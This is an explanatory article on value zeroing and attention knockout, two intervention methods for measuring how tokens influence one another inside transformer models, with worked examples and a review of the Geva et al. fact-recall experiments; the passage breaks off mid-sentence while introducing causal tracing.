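# Value zeroing and attention knockout: measuring by intervention how transformer tokens influence one another

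## How attention moves information between tokens

Value zeroing and attention knockout are two methods for measuring how much the tokens inside a transformer influence one another. The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many models of speech and images. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text, short stretches of sound in speech, and small patches in images. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. The vector starts out reflecting the token and its position, and by the last layer it also reflects the surrounding tokens. For example, in the sentence "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb is "do" rather than "does" because "pictures", three words earlier, is plural. A model that predicts the verb for this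 reason has to move the information that "pictures" is plural to the position where it predicts the verb.

Context mixing is when a token's representation at a given layer takes in information from other tokens. The term and the example sentence appear in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which introduced value zeroing. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout. Both methods interfere with attention, one component of the transformer layer, and measure what changes.

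### One layer, step by step

A layer receives one vector $x_i$ for each token $i$. Its attention component consists of several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own matrices. A single head first computes three vectors from every token:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V + b_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value vector. Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and they stay the same for every input. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ give a score, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

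$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The number $d$ is the count of entries in a query vector. The weights are positive and sum to one over all $j$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, yield weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the sum is fixed, no weight can change alone. The head's output for token $i$ is then the weighted sum of the value vectors:

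$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The receiving token, $i$, is the token whose representation the layer is building. The source token, $j$, is the token it attends to, and an attention edge is the connection between the two in one head and one layer. Geva and colleagues instead use "source" for the position that attends and "target" for the position it attends to.

The layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by an output matrix $W_O$. The result, $o_i$, equals a sum over heads in which each head has its own block of that matrix, $o_i = \sum_h z_i^h W_O^h$. Two further steps complete the layer:

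$$u_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i + o_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i))$$

The addition of $x_i$ is the residual connection, which passes the old representation through along with the new information. Layer normalisation (LN) rescales the entries of a vector to a standard mean and spread. The feed-forward network (FFN) multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, uses this order. Many later models, including Llama-3.1, normalise the vector before attention. In GPT-J, one of the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, attention and the feed-forward network process the same input in parallel, so attention's output reaches a feed-forward network only in the next layer.

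Of these steps, only the sum for $z_i$ combines the vectors of different positions. The residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network each take the vector of token $i$ and return a vector for token $i$. Attention is therefore, in the words of Geva and colleagues, "the only module that communicates information between positions". Within one layer, token $j$ can affect another token $i$ through its value vector and through its key, which helps to set the attention weights. Value zeroing sets $v_j$ to zero and leaves the weights unchanged, while attention knockout sets the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity, which makes $\alpha_{ij}$ zero. Intervening in one layer blocks only the information that would have moved in that layer. The vector $x_i$ may already hold information about token $j$ from earlier layers, which the intervention does not remove.

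The type of model determines which source tokens a receiving token can attend to. In an encoder-only model such as BERT, every token can attend to every token in the text. In a decoder-only model such as GPT-2 or Llama, which predicts the next token from those so far, a mask sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every later token, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An encoder-decoder model, often used for translation, has an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. The decoder attends both to its own earlier tokens and to the encoder's vectors, which supply the keys and values in the second case.

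### Why a large weight can mean a small contribution

Token $i$ receives the product $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ from token $j$, so how much token $j$ matters depends on the length of the value vector $v_j$ as well as on the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Many studies have used the weight alone as the measure, and *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this leaves out the value vector. Suppose three source tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and value vectors of length 0.1, 2 and 1. The products have lengths of 0.07, 0.4 and 0.1, so the token with the largest weight contributes least.

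Kobayashi and colleagues found that short value vectors largely offset the large attention weights on separator tokens in BERT. They ran the model on 992 Wikipedia passages, each made of two paragraphs with a separator after each one. Earlier work by Clark and colleagues had found that separators attract very large weights, although changing the weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the weight on each token with the length of its value vector after the output matrix. The rank correlation was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Vector length was also closely related to word frequency, with longer vectors for rarer words (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the weight was not (0.06). Their norm-based score replaces the weight with the length of the vector after it is multiplied by the weight.

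A token that draws much attention and gives little in return is an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats this mismatch as the essential property, since a high weight alone could equally belong to a token that matters. Often the sink is the first token of the text. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), its value vector is typically three to ten times shorter than others in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) contains a short derivation of what a head gains from this. The length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths, so

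$$\|z_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \|v_j\|$$

The weights must sum to one even when the text contains nothing useful to the head. If most of the weight falls on short vectors, $z_i$ is also short, and the layer's attention step barely changes $x_i$.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, compared how much attention image tokens receive with how much they contribute to the attention output in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In four of these models, at the layer where image sinks are strongest, a few image tokens held 29 to 77 per cent of the attention on the image but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the attention output, by vector length. When the researchers edited the keys of these tokens so that the attention went elsewhere, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The image sinks in Google's Gemma-4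 models look the same on a map of attention weights, but their value vectors have ordinary length, and the same edit shifted the predicted probabilities far more in the worst case.

Direction matters too, because vectors in a sum can reinforce or oppose one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the contribution of a source token as a product of three factors, with $\tilde{v}_j$ for the value vector after the output matrix:

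$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the weight alone accounted for 5.5 per cent of the variance in $c_{ij}$ over all tokens, and for 45 per cent when the first token was excluded. With that token excluded, weight and direction together accounted for 83 per cent. These percentages depend on $c_{ij}$ being the right definition of a contribution. A removal test gives more independent support. In four language models, the researchers zeroed the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest, and prediction suffered most when the tokens were chosen by $c_{ij}$. Their main comparison excluded the sinks.

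Cunningham and Muça Cirone examined the first token separately. Its value vector is short but points slightly away from those of the other tokens. When they shrank this vector step by step towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model, prediction got steadily worse, which complicates the view that the first token is an idle sink. A short value vector can evidently still affect prediction, at least when many receiving tokens put most of their weight on it.

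Even an exact account of $z_i$ would leave out the later steps in the layer, none of which show in the attention weights. The residual connection adds $x_i$, which may be a much longer vector than $z_i$. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum, and the feed-forward network can enlarge a small difference or shrink a large one. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* stresses that most of an encoder's parameters are in the feed-forward networks, outside attention. It also cites 2021 follow-up work by Kobayashi's group, which found that the residual connection and layer normalisation cancel much of the mixing.

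The best-known dispute about attention weights began with an older kind of network. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, their rank correlation was about 0.37 with a gradient-based measure and 0.30 with the effect of leaving the word out. Jain and Wallace could also very often construct quite different weights that led to nearly the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlations but objected that the constructed weights had been altered for one text at a time, separately from the network that computes them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to produce different weights, the results differed less from the originals.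 In their view, attention offers *an* explanation, though not necessarily the only one. Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, removed words and measured how soon the model's decision changed. Weights combined with gradients predicted this better than weights alone, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mostly on experiments. The recurrent models in the first exchange also lacked the stacked layers that make attention weights harder to interpret in a transformer.

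### Explanation by removal

Leaving out a word and measuring how the prediction changes, the benchmark in part of that dispute, is one of many removal-based methods. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 existing methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input and measuring the effect. They connect the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except in one circumstance. They classify methods by how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they condense the results into a score. Intervening inside a transformer requires deciding what to remove, what to replace it with, and where to measure the effect.

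Removing a token by changing its input vector also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, so the measured effect mixes the loss of the token's content with a change in how attention is distributed. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* gives this as the reason for removing only the value vector. Attention knockout removes chosen edges. The number of things removed at once also matters. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either one may change little, so testing one token at a time would make both seem unimportant. Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues discuss avoid this by averaging over many combinations, which takes much more computation.

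A removed feature has to be replaced with some value, because the network needs a number in every slot. Common choices are zeros, a fixed default such as grey pixels, or an average over other possible values. A network trained without missing features processes zero like any other value, not as a sign that something is missing. Covert and colleagues favour averaging over the values that the missing feature could have had, given the rest of the input. They argue that only this procedure is consistent with the axioms of probability, but it is hard to compute. Zero has a clearer meaning inside attention than at the input, because a value vector of zeros adds nothing to the sum $z_i$. The resulting sum may still be one that the rest of the layer rarely receives in normal use.

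Covert and colleagues note that the effect of an intervention can be measured on a prediction, a loss, a hidden layer or any other node in the computation. Value zeroing compares the receiving token's vector $\tilde{x}_i$ at the end of the layer with and without the source token. Attention knockout, as Geva and colleagues use it, measures the change at the model's output, in the probability of the word the model would otherwise have predicted. Many layers can lie between these two points, and a change that is large at the first may have faded by the second.

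## Value zeroing step by step

Hosein Mohebbi, Willem Zuidema, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi introduced value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, a paper for the computational linguistics conference EACL. The method scores every pair of tokens in every layer, whereas many explanation methods give each token a single score for its importance to the model's final decision. Each pair's score estimates how much token $i$'s new representation depends on token $j$. To compute it, one runs the layer again without the content of token $j$ and measures how much token $i$'s new representation changes.

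### The procedure

The model first processes the whole text as usual, and the researcher saves the vectors that enter and leave each layer. The rest happens for one layer and one source token at a time:

1. Run the layer again from its saved input vectors.
2. In every head, replace the value vector $v_j$ with a vector of zeros. Leave the queries and keys alone, so that all attention weights stay the same.
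3. Let the layer finish as usual, with the output matrix, the residual connection, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. Call the result for token $i$ $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$, where the superscript means "without $j$".
4. Compute the cosine distance between this vector and the original $\tilde{x}_i$.

In each head, the second step changes the output for token $i$ to

$$z_i^{\neg j} = \sum_{m \neq j} \alpha_{im} v_m = z_i - \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

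The other source tokens contribute exactly what they did before. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ also keeps its value, but it now multiplies zero. The score is

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{x}_i \cdot \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}}{\|\tilde{x}_i\| \, \|\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\|}$$

The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Because the vectors are compared at the end of the layer, the score also reflects the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network. Every rerun starts from the saved input, so zeroing in one layer does not affect the scores of the next.

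### A three-token example

This example uses a layer with one head, no normalisation or feed-forward network, and an output matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. The residual connection adds the receiving token's old vector, $(-1, 1)$. The receiving token attends to three source tokens, S, A and B. Like an attention sink, S gets most of the attention weight and has a very short value vector.

| Source token | Weight | Value vector | Weighted value | Layer output without it | Cosine distance | Share of row |
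|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | (−0.70, 1.20) | 0.0013 | 7% |
| A | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | (−0.92, 1.20) | 0.016 | 78% |
| B | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.20) | (−0.62, 1.00) | 0.003 | 15% |

The weighted values add up to a head output of $(0.38, 0.20)$, and adding the residual connection gives a layer output of $(-0.62, 1.20)$. Zeroing S's value vector subtracts 0.08 from the first entry and rotates the layer output only slightly, while zeroing A's value vector rotates it by about 10 degrees. S receives more than five times as much attention as A, but its score is about one twelfth of A's.

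A's weighted value is one and a half times as long as B's, but its cosine distance is five times larger. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so a source token that turns the output twice as far gets a score about four times as high. Cosine-based scores therefore exaggerate the lead of the strongest source tokens, and A's 78 per cent does not measure the share of information that came from A.

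### What the matrix shows

For a text of $n$ tokens, the scores for one layer form an $n \times n$ matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how much source token $j$ influenced receiving token $i$. Researchers usually divide each row by its sum, as in the last column of the table above, so that the scores for each receiving token add up to one. The columns have no fixed sum. A source token that influences many others appears as a dark vertical line when the matrix is drawn as a heatmap.

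Dividing by the row sum makes rows comparable but hides how much mixing took place. If the residual vector in the example were ten times longer, $(-10, 10)$, with everything else the same, attention would barely affect the output, and the sum of the three distances would be over a hundred times smaller. After division, A would still have 67 per cent of the row, B 28 per cent and S 5 per cent. The divided scores alone therefore don't show whether a layer changed the token's representation substantially or hardly at all.

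The diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ measures the effect of zeroing token $i$'s own value vector. This removes only what the token receives from itself through attention, and its old vector $x_i$ still arrives through the residual connection. A low diagonal entry therefore does not mean that the layer discarded the token's earlier content. If A in the example were the receiving token itself, its diagonal entry would be 0.016, while removing the residual vector instead would change the output by a cosine distance of about 0.99.

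In his blog post *Value Zeroing*, Mohebbi applies the method to RoBERTa, an encoder-only model similar to BERT, using the sentence "Either you win the game or you … the game", with a mask token in the gap. In the first two layers, the highest scores are near the diagonal, where tokens take in their immediate neighbours, and between "either" and "or". In layers 4 to 7, matching words in the two halves exchange information: "you" with "you", "game" with "game", and "win" with the gap. Layers 9 to 11 show vertical lines at "win" and "or". In the final layer only the diagonal is high, which Mohebbi interprets as hardly any mixing. The pattern fits the task, since the missing verb is presumably "lose" and the model needs "win" to predict it. But this is one sentence, chosen because it was striking, and systematic tests need many sentences in which the relevant word is known in advance.

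### Why the token stays in place

Deleting a token from the input or masking it to test its contribution changes its query and key as well as its value, and so changes the attention weights. The researcher then measures how tokens mix when that token is missing, rather than how they mixed in the original text.

The blog post uses an example from 2021 work by Madsen. A sentiment classifier labels the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." as positive and attends mostly to "great". When a mask token replaces "great", the classifier is just as confident as before. According to Mohebbi, the model compensates by shifting attention towards "liked", the second positive word, so the unchanged confidence does not show that "great" had not mattered or that a method that highlights it is unfaithful. With value zeroing, "liked" keeps its original weight and cannot take over the weight of "great",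 so the loss of "great" shows up in the receiving token's vector.

The example has a second problem besides the shift in attention. Even with all attention weights fixed, "liked" might supply enough positive evidence to keep the classifier confident, so a researcher who zeroed the value vector of "great" and looked only at the classifier's confidence could find no effect. Value zeroing avoids this problem by comparing vectors at the end of the layer, where a missing contribution can be visible even if the final decision stays the same.

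A test that lets attention shift can also be useful. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe two ways to test explanations by removing words. In the first, the model recomputes its attention on the damaged text, so the test shows which words could be useful to the model when it is free to adapt. This suits the question of what would happen if a word were absent. In the second, they reuse the attention weights from the original text, so the change in output comes mainly from the lost content. Value zeroing belongs with the second, although it keeps the weights fixed only within the layer under study, and its usual score measures the change only at that layer's output.

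In *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers*, a 2025 tutorial with code, Mohebbi also claims that value zeroing avoids giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. He argues that the token keeps its identity within the layer, which is true of its query and key. But later steps in the layer can still receive an unusual vector, especially when the zeroed token had a large weight and a long value vector. Heads with an attention sink already produce short outputs in normal use, so the problem probably varies from head to head.

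Value patching avoids zeros by inserting a value vector from another text. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) applied it to short biographies in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*. They made a second version of each biography by swapping every word that revealed the person's gender for its opposite, so that a male actor's name became "Amy Willinsky", "actor" became "actress" and "he" became "she". They ran the model on the altered text and stored its value vectors. Then they ran it on the original text, replaced the value vector of one token in one layer with the stored one, and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. As in value zeroing, the layer's attention weights stay the same. The inserted vector comes from a real text and differs from the original mainly in the information under study. But unlike value zeroing, value patching requires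 someone to write a suitable counterpart for every text, and the result describes only the contrast between the two versions.

### The choice of distance

The fourth step could use Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between the two vectors, instead of cosine distance. In the example, S, A and B would then score 0.08, 0.30 and 0.20. The order is the same, but the shares are more even, at 14, 52 and 34 per cent. The two measures disagree most when a source token's contribution points in the same direction as the layer output. Zeroing it then shortens the output without changing its direction, so the cosine distance is zero but the Euclidean distance is not. This matters little in BERT, where the layer ends with a normalisation that largely fixes the vector's length. In models that normalise before attention, the output can vary in length, and cosine distance does not measure that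 change.

Another known weakness of cosine is that a few vector entries can dominate the result, because in many transformers they are far larger than the rest. A measure that compares only the order of the entries, such as Spearman's rank correlation, would avoid this.

Large entries should do little harm in value zeroing, though, because the two vectors are so alike. Both vectors belong to the same token in the same layer and differ only by the effect of one source token. An entry that is huge in one is usually about as large in the other. Write $R$ for the size of such a shared entry. If $R$ is much larger than everything else, then

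$$C_{ij} \approx \frac{\|\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\|^2}{2R^2}$$

The denominator is the same for every source token in the row, so dividing by the row sum cancels it. This leaves the squared Euclidean distance, which ranks the source tokens in the same order as the Euclidean distance. Comparing two different words would be riskier, because a large shared entry could make unrelated words look alike.

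### Decoders and groups of tokens

In a decoder-only model, a token can affect only itself and later tokens. Zeroing the value vector of token $j$ therefore leaves the rows above $j$ unchanged, so every entry above the matrix's diagonal is zero. The first token attends only to itself, so once each row is divided by its sum, the first row's only nonzero entry is 1, however small the original distance was. Later rows divide the same total among more source tokens, so a share of 20 per cent is unremarkable in row 3 but large in row 300.

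The researcher also has to choose the right row. Amirzadeh and colleagues applied value zeroing to BERT and GPT-2 to see which earlier words determined a pronoun such as "his" in "much of his work is in theater". For BERT, they replaced the pronoun with a mask token and read the row for that position. For GPT-2, they cut the text off after "of" and read the row for "of", because the model predicts the next word from that position.

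Encoder-decoder models need three matrices per pair of layers: one for the encoder, one for the decoder's attention to its own earlier tokens, and one for the decoder's attention to the encoder. Zeroing the value vectors that the decoder computes from each encoder token in turn gives the third matrix, which has a row for each decoder token and a column for each encoder token. Mohebbi's code for the speech model Whisper computes all three. Whisper's encoder and decoder each apply an extra normalisation after the last layer, and the code applies it to the altered vectors too. Otherwise, it would compare vectors that had been through this normalisation with vectors that had not.

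The rule that attention weights stay fixed has a small exception in encoder-decoder models. A decoder layer attends first to the decoder's own tokens and then to the encoder's. Zeroing a value vector in the first step leaves that step's weights unchanged but alters its output, which supplies the queries for the second step. The weights on the encoder's tokens can therefore change within the same layer.

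A word often spans several tokens, and researchers usually want a score for the whole word. Amirzadeh and colleagues zeroed the pieces of a word one at a time and kept the highest score. Mohebbi zeroes all the tokens of the source word together, which he needs for speech, where one word can cover many short stretches of sound. If $I$ is the set of tokens in the receiving word and $J$ the set in the source word, the score is the average change over the receiving tokens:

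$$C_{I \leftarrow J} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{n \in I} \left(1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_n, \tilde{x}_n^{\neg J})\right)$$

The joint score generally differs from the sum of the separate ones. In the three-token example, zeroing S and A together gives a cosine distance of 0.024, while their separate distances add up to 0.017. The example has no nonlinear component, so the difference comes entirely from the cosine. In a full layer, normalisation and the feed-forward network add further interactions. Scores are therefore hard to compare across studies that score words differently.

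### Cost and the Inseq implementation

Value zeroing takes $n$ reruns of each layer for a text of $n$ tokens. Zeroing the value vector of token $j$ and rerunning the layer gives new vectors for all receiving tokens at once, and comparing each with its original fills column $j$. A model with $L$ layers therefore needs $nL$ layer runs, about as much computation as $n$ ordinary passes through the model. For a sentence of 20 tokens and a model of 12 layers, this means 240 layer runs, whereas rerunning the layer separately for each pair would take 4,800.

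Part of each rerun is also avoidable. Since the attention weights stay the same, the new attention output is simply the old one minus the contribution of token $j$:

$$o_i^{\neg j} = o_i - \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h W_O^h$$

Only the steps after attention need recomputing. If only one receiving token matters, such as the position of a missing word, the feed-forward network processes one altered vector per source token in each layer, about as many as in one ordinary pass. The full matrix for a text of $n$ tokens requires $n^2$ vectors per layer, so doubling the text's length at least quadruples the work.

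Inseq, an open-source Python library for explaining the output of language models, includes value zeroing. The user can choose cosine or Euclidean distance. Inseq zeroes the value vector in every head by default, but according to its documentation page, *Attribution Methods*, the user can also select one head, a range or list of heads, or different heads in each layer, and so measure how much a source token contributes through a particular head. Encoder-decoder models have separate settings for the three types of attention. The result contains one score for each combination of source token, generated token and layer. The user can look at one layer or combine them, for example by rollout, which multiplies the matrices of successive layers.

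Huang and Chan timed Inseq's version of value zeroing on film reviews. With Llama-3.1-8B, it took 45.2 seconds per review, compared with 0.31 seconds for reading off the attention weights and 0.63 for a simple gradient-based score. With Mistral-7B, it took 47.8 seconds. That is practical for a few hundred texts but slow for a large collection. These times are for one implementation on one graphics card, and a program that used the shortcut above might be considerably faster.

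Huang and Chan ran Inseq's version of value zeroing, which compares hidden states with and without the zeroing and does not use the predicted word, so it does not directly measure how removing a word changes the predicted probability. They assume that it does, and for that reason also suggest that it should in theory be unbeatable at finding the words whose removal changes that probability most.

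## Attention knockout step by step

Attention knockout disables attention edges and measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes, whereas value zeroing measures a change within one layer. Geva and colleagues took the idea of knockout from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and observe what goes wrong in the organism.

### The procedure

GPT-2 continues the text "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The following steps test whether the position that produces this answer takes information directly from "Beats Music":

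1. Run the model on the text and record the most probable next token, $a$, with its probability $P(a)$.
2. Choose the receiving token and the source tokens. Here the receiving token is "by", because the model predicts the next token from the last position. The source tokens are those of "Beats Music".
3. Choose a layer window, for example nine consecutive layers.
4. In every head of these layers, set the scores between the receiving token and the source tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.
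5. Let the model run to the end and record the new probability of the same token, $\tilde{P}(a)$.
6. Move the window up by one layer and repeat.

For a receiving token $i$, a set of source tokens $J$ and a layer window $W$, the fourth step is

$$s_{ij}^{\ell,h} \leftarrow -\infty \qquad \text{for all } j \in J,\ \ell \in W \text{ and all heads } h$$

Setting the score to $-\infty$ blocks the edge because $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, while a score of zero would not, since $\exp(0) = 1$. In a decoder-only model, the knockout only adds entries to the mask that already hides later tokens. The remaining weights rise so that they still sum to 1, which does not happen in value zeroing.

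The result is the relative change in probability, which Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, write as

$$\Delta = \frac{\tilde{P}(a) - P(a)}{P(a)}$$

If the probability of "Apple" falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the change is −60 per cent. The lowest point on a plot of these changes against window position marks the layers where the blocked edges matter most. In a knockout, unlike in value zeroing, the altered vector passes into all later layers. The method needs one extra run of the model per window position for each group of source tokens, so a 48-layer model takes about 48 runs per group, regardless of the text's length.

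### Which edges to block

Knockout usually blocks many attention edges at once. The largest GPT-2 model has 25 heads per layer, so blocking the last position from attending to a three-token subject over nine layers removes 675 edges.

Blocking one source token at a time can miss information that several tokens share. Blocking them as a group captures that information but does not show which token supplied it. Similarly, a researcher can restrict the fourth step to a single head, but other heads may have the same effect. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several heads in the decoder-only model Pythia-2.8b that each raise the score of the correct answer to the same query, so knocking out any one of them might change the prediction very little.

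The choice of receiving token determines which routes the test covers. If the block applies only to the last position, the test covers only the direct route, because information about "Beats Music" can still move to "owned" and from there to "by". Chughtai and colleagues saw signs that information about the subject does move to the words in between, but did not study this rigorously. A wider block can stop every later token from attending to the source token. Sharma and colleagues used this version in 2024 on Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a running summary of the text, as Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. The wider block also closes the indirect routes within the chosen layers, but a drop in probability then can't be traced to a particular receiving token.

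### How to measure the effect

Relative change in probability is easy to understand, but it depends on how certain the model was before the knockout. Logits are the raw scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and a knockout lowers the logit of the correct one by 2. If the probability of that answer was 99 per cent, it falls to 93 per cent, a relative change of −6 per cent. If it was 50 per cent, it falls to 12 per cent, a relative change of −76 per cent.

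The difference in logits between the correct answer $r$ and a chosen wrong answer $r'$ avoids this problem:

$$\mathrm{LD}(r, r') = \mathrm{logit}(r) - \mathrm{logit}(r')$$

It falls by 2 in both cases. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) used this measure when replacing internal vectors in a small transformer that finds paths through tree diagrams. Its drawback is that someone has to choose which wrong answer to compare with the right one, and the result applies only to that pair. Fierro and colleagues compared probabilities with logits in causal tracing, a related method, and found that probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens relative to others. They based their main causal tracing conclusions on logits but still reported their knockouts as relative changes in probability.

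A knockout can also make the correct answer more probable. Endy and colleagues adapted the method to Mamba, whose layers can be rewritten in a form that resembles attention. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They had no explanation for this. Averages over many queries can hide such cases if increases and decreases cancel out.

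### The fact-recall experiment of 2023

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to study how a model retrieves a fact. They took their queries from CounterFact, a dataset of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an attribute. In the example, the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is ownership and the attribute is "Apple". They kept only the queries that the model answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). If an answer spanned several tokens, they counted only the first, so "Wash" could stand for "Washington".

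Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens, to the non-subject tokens and to itself, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the non-subject tokens cut it by at most 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The researchers concluded that the last position takes in essential information about the relation first and about the subject later.

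The researchers checked whether this order merely reflected the order of words. The subject mattered in the same range of layers whether it opened the query or came later. The non-subject tokens had a larger and more spread-out effect when they came first, which the researchers attributed to the special role of the first position in the text.

Geva and colleagues also tested which subject token supplies the information in GPT-2. A name such as "Pietro Mennea" spans four tokens, and in a decoder-only model only the last can attend to all the others. They blocked every subject token except one. The prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent when the last subject token was among those blocked, but the model usually still made the same prediction when that token was the only one left unblocked. The last subject token therefore carries most of the information from the name that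 the model uses for the prediction, including anything it has received from the earlier tokens.

### What the information is

The knockouts show where essential information travels, but not what that information is. The last subject token could be supplying the answer itself, the company's identity, or just a sign that the text is about a company, and Geva and colleagues needed other experiments to find out which.

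Geva and colleagues first translated the vector of the last subject token into words, using the part of the model that turns final vectors into predictions. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Across many subjects, they then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Removing the output of ten consecutive feed-forward networks in the early layers lowered it by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent. The early feed-forward networks therefore appear to add facts about the subject before the last position retrieves any of them. They acknowledge that the translation into words is only approximate, especially in early layers.

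They then translated the output of attention at the last position. They counted an extraction event whenever the top word in a layer matched the model's final answer:

$$\arg\max (E\, o_N^{\ell}) = a$$

Here $N$ is the last position, $o_N^{\ell}$ is the attention output in layer $\ell$ and $E$ is the matrix that assigns each word a score. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of queries, mostly in the upper layers where blocking the subject had done most damage. The experiment was then repeated with knockouts, giving these percentages of queries with an extraction event:

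| Tokens blocked from the last position | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| All subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Last subject token only | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All non-subject tokens, including the last position | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Last position only | 39.4 | 46.7 |
| All except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Blocking the subject more than halved the rate in both models. In GPT-2, blocking the non-subject tokens lowered the rate almost as much, and every block lowered it by at least a third, so the fall to 30.2 per cent does not show that the subject is the only source of the answer. Geva and colleagues emphasise the last row, where GPT-2 still reached 44.4 per cent with only two positions open, and conclude that the critical information is concentrated in those positions. The GPT-J figures support this less well, since the rate was higher when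 all subject tokens stayed open and everything else was blocked. Earlier subject tokens, or the first position in the text, may contribute more in that model.

The researchers also ran two tests of whether attention copies an answer already prominent in the subject's vector. At extraction events in GPT-2, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in that vector but first in the attention output. When the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. So attention selects one fact from many, and it depends on the earlier enrichment. In 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the matrices of a single head already linked a subject token to the answer.

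From all this, Geva and colleagues infer three steps:

1. The early feed-forward networks enrich the last subject token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the matching fact from the subject's vector.

The knockouts support the two movements of information to the last position and their order. The evidence for the enrichment, and for the claim that the extracted information is the answer, comes from the translations into words and the other interventions. Even the link between non-subject tokens and the relation is an assumption, since some of these tokens may do nothing to express the relation.

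### How causal tracing differs

Causal tracing is an older way to locate facts in a model. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022, along with CounterFact. It requires three kinds of run. The first processes the normal text and saves all internal vectors. The second adds random noise to the subject's input vectors, which usually makes the correct answer much less probable. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one saved vector, or the output of one component, at a chosen token and layer. The indirect effect is the probability that this restoration recovers:

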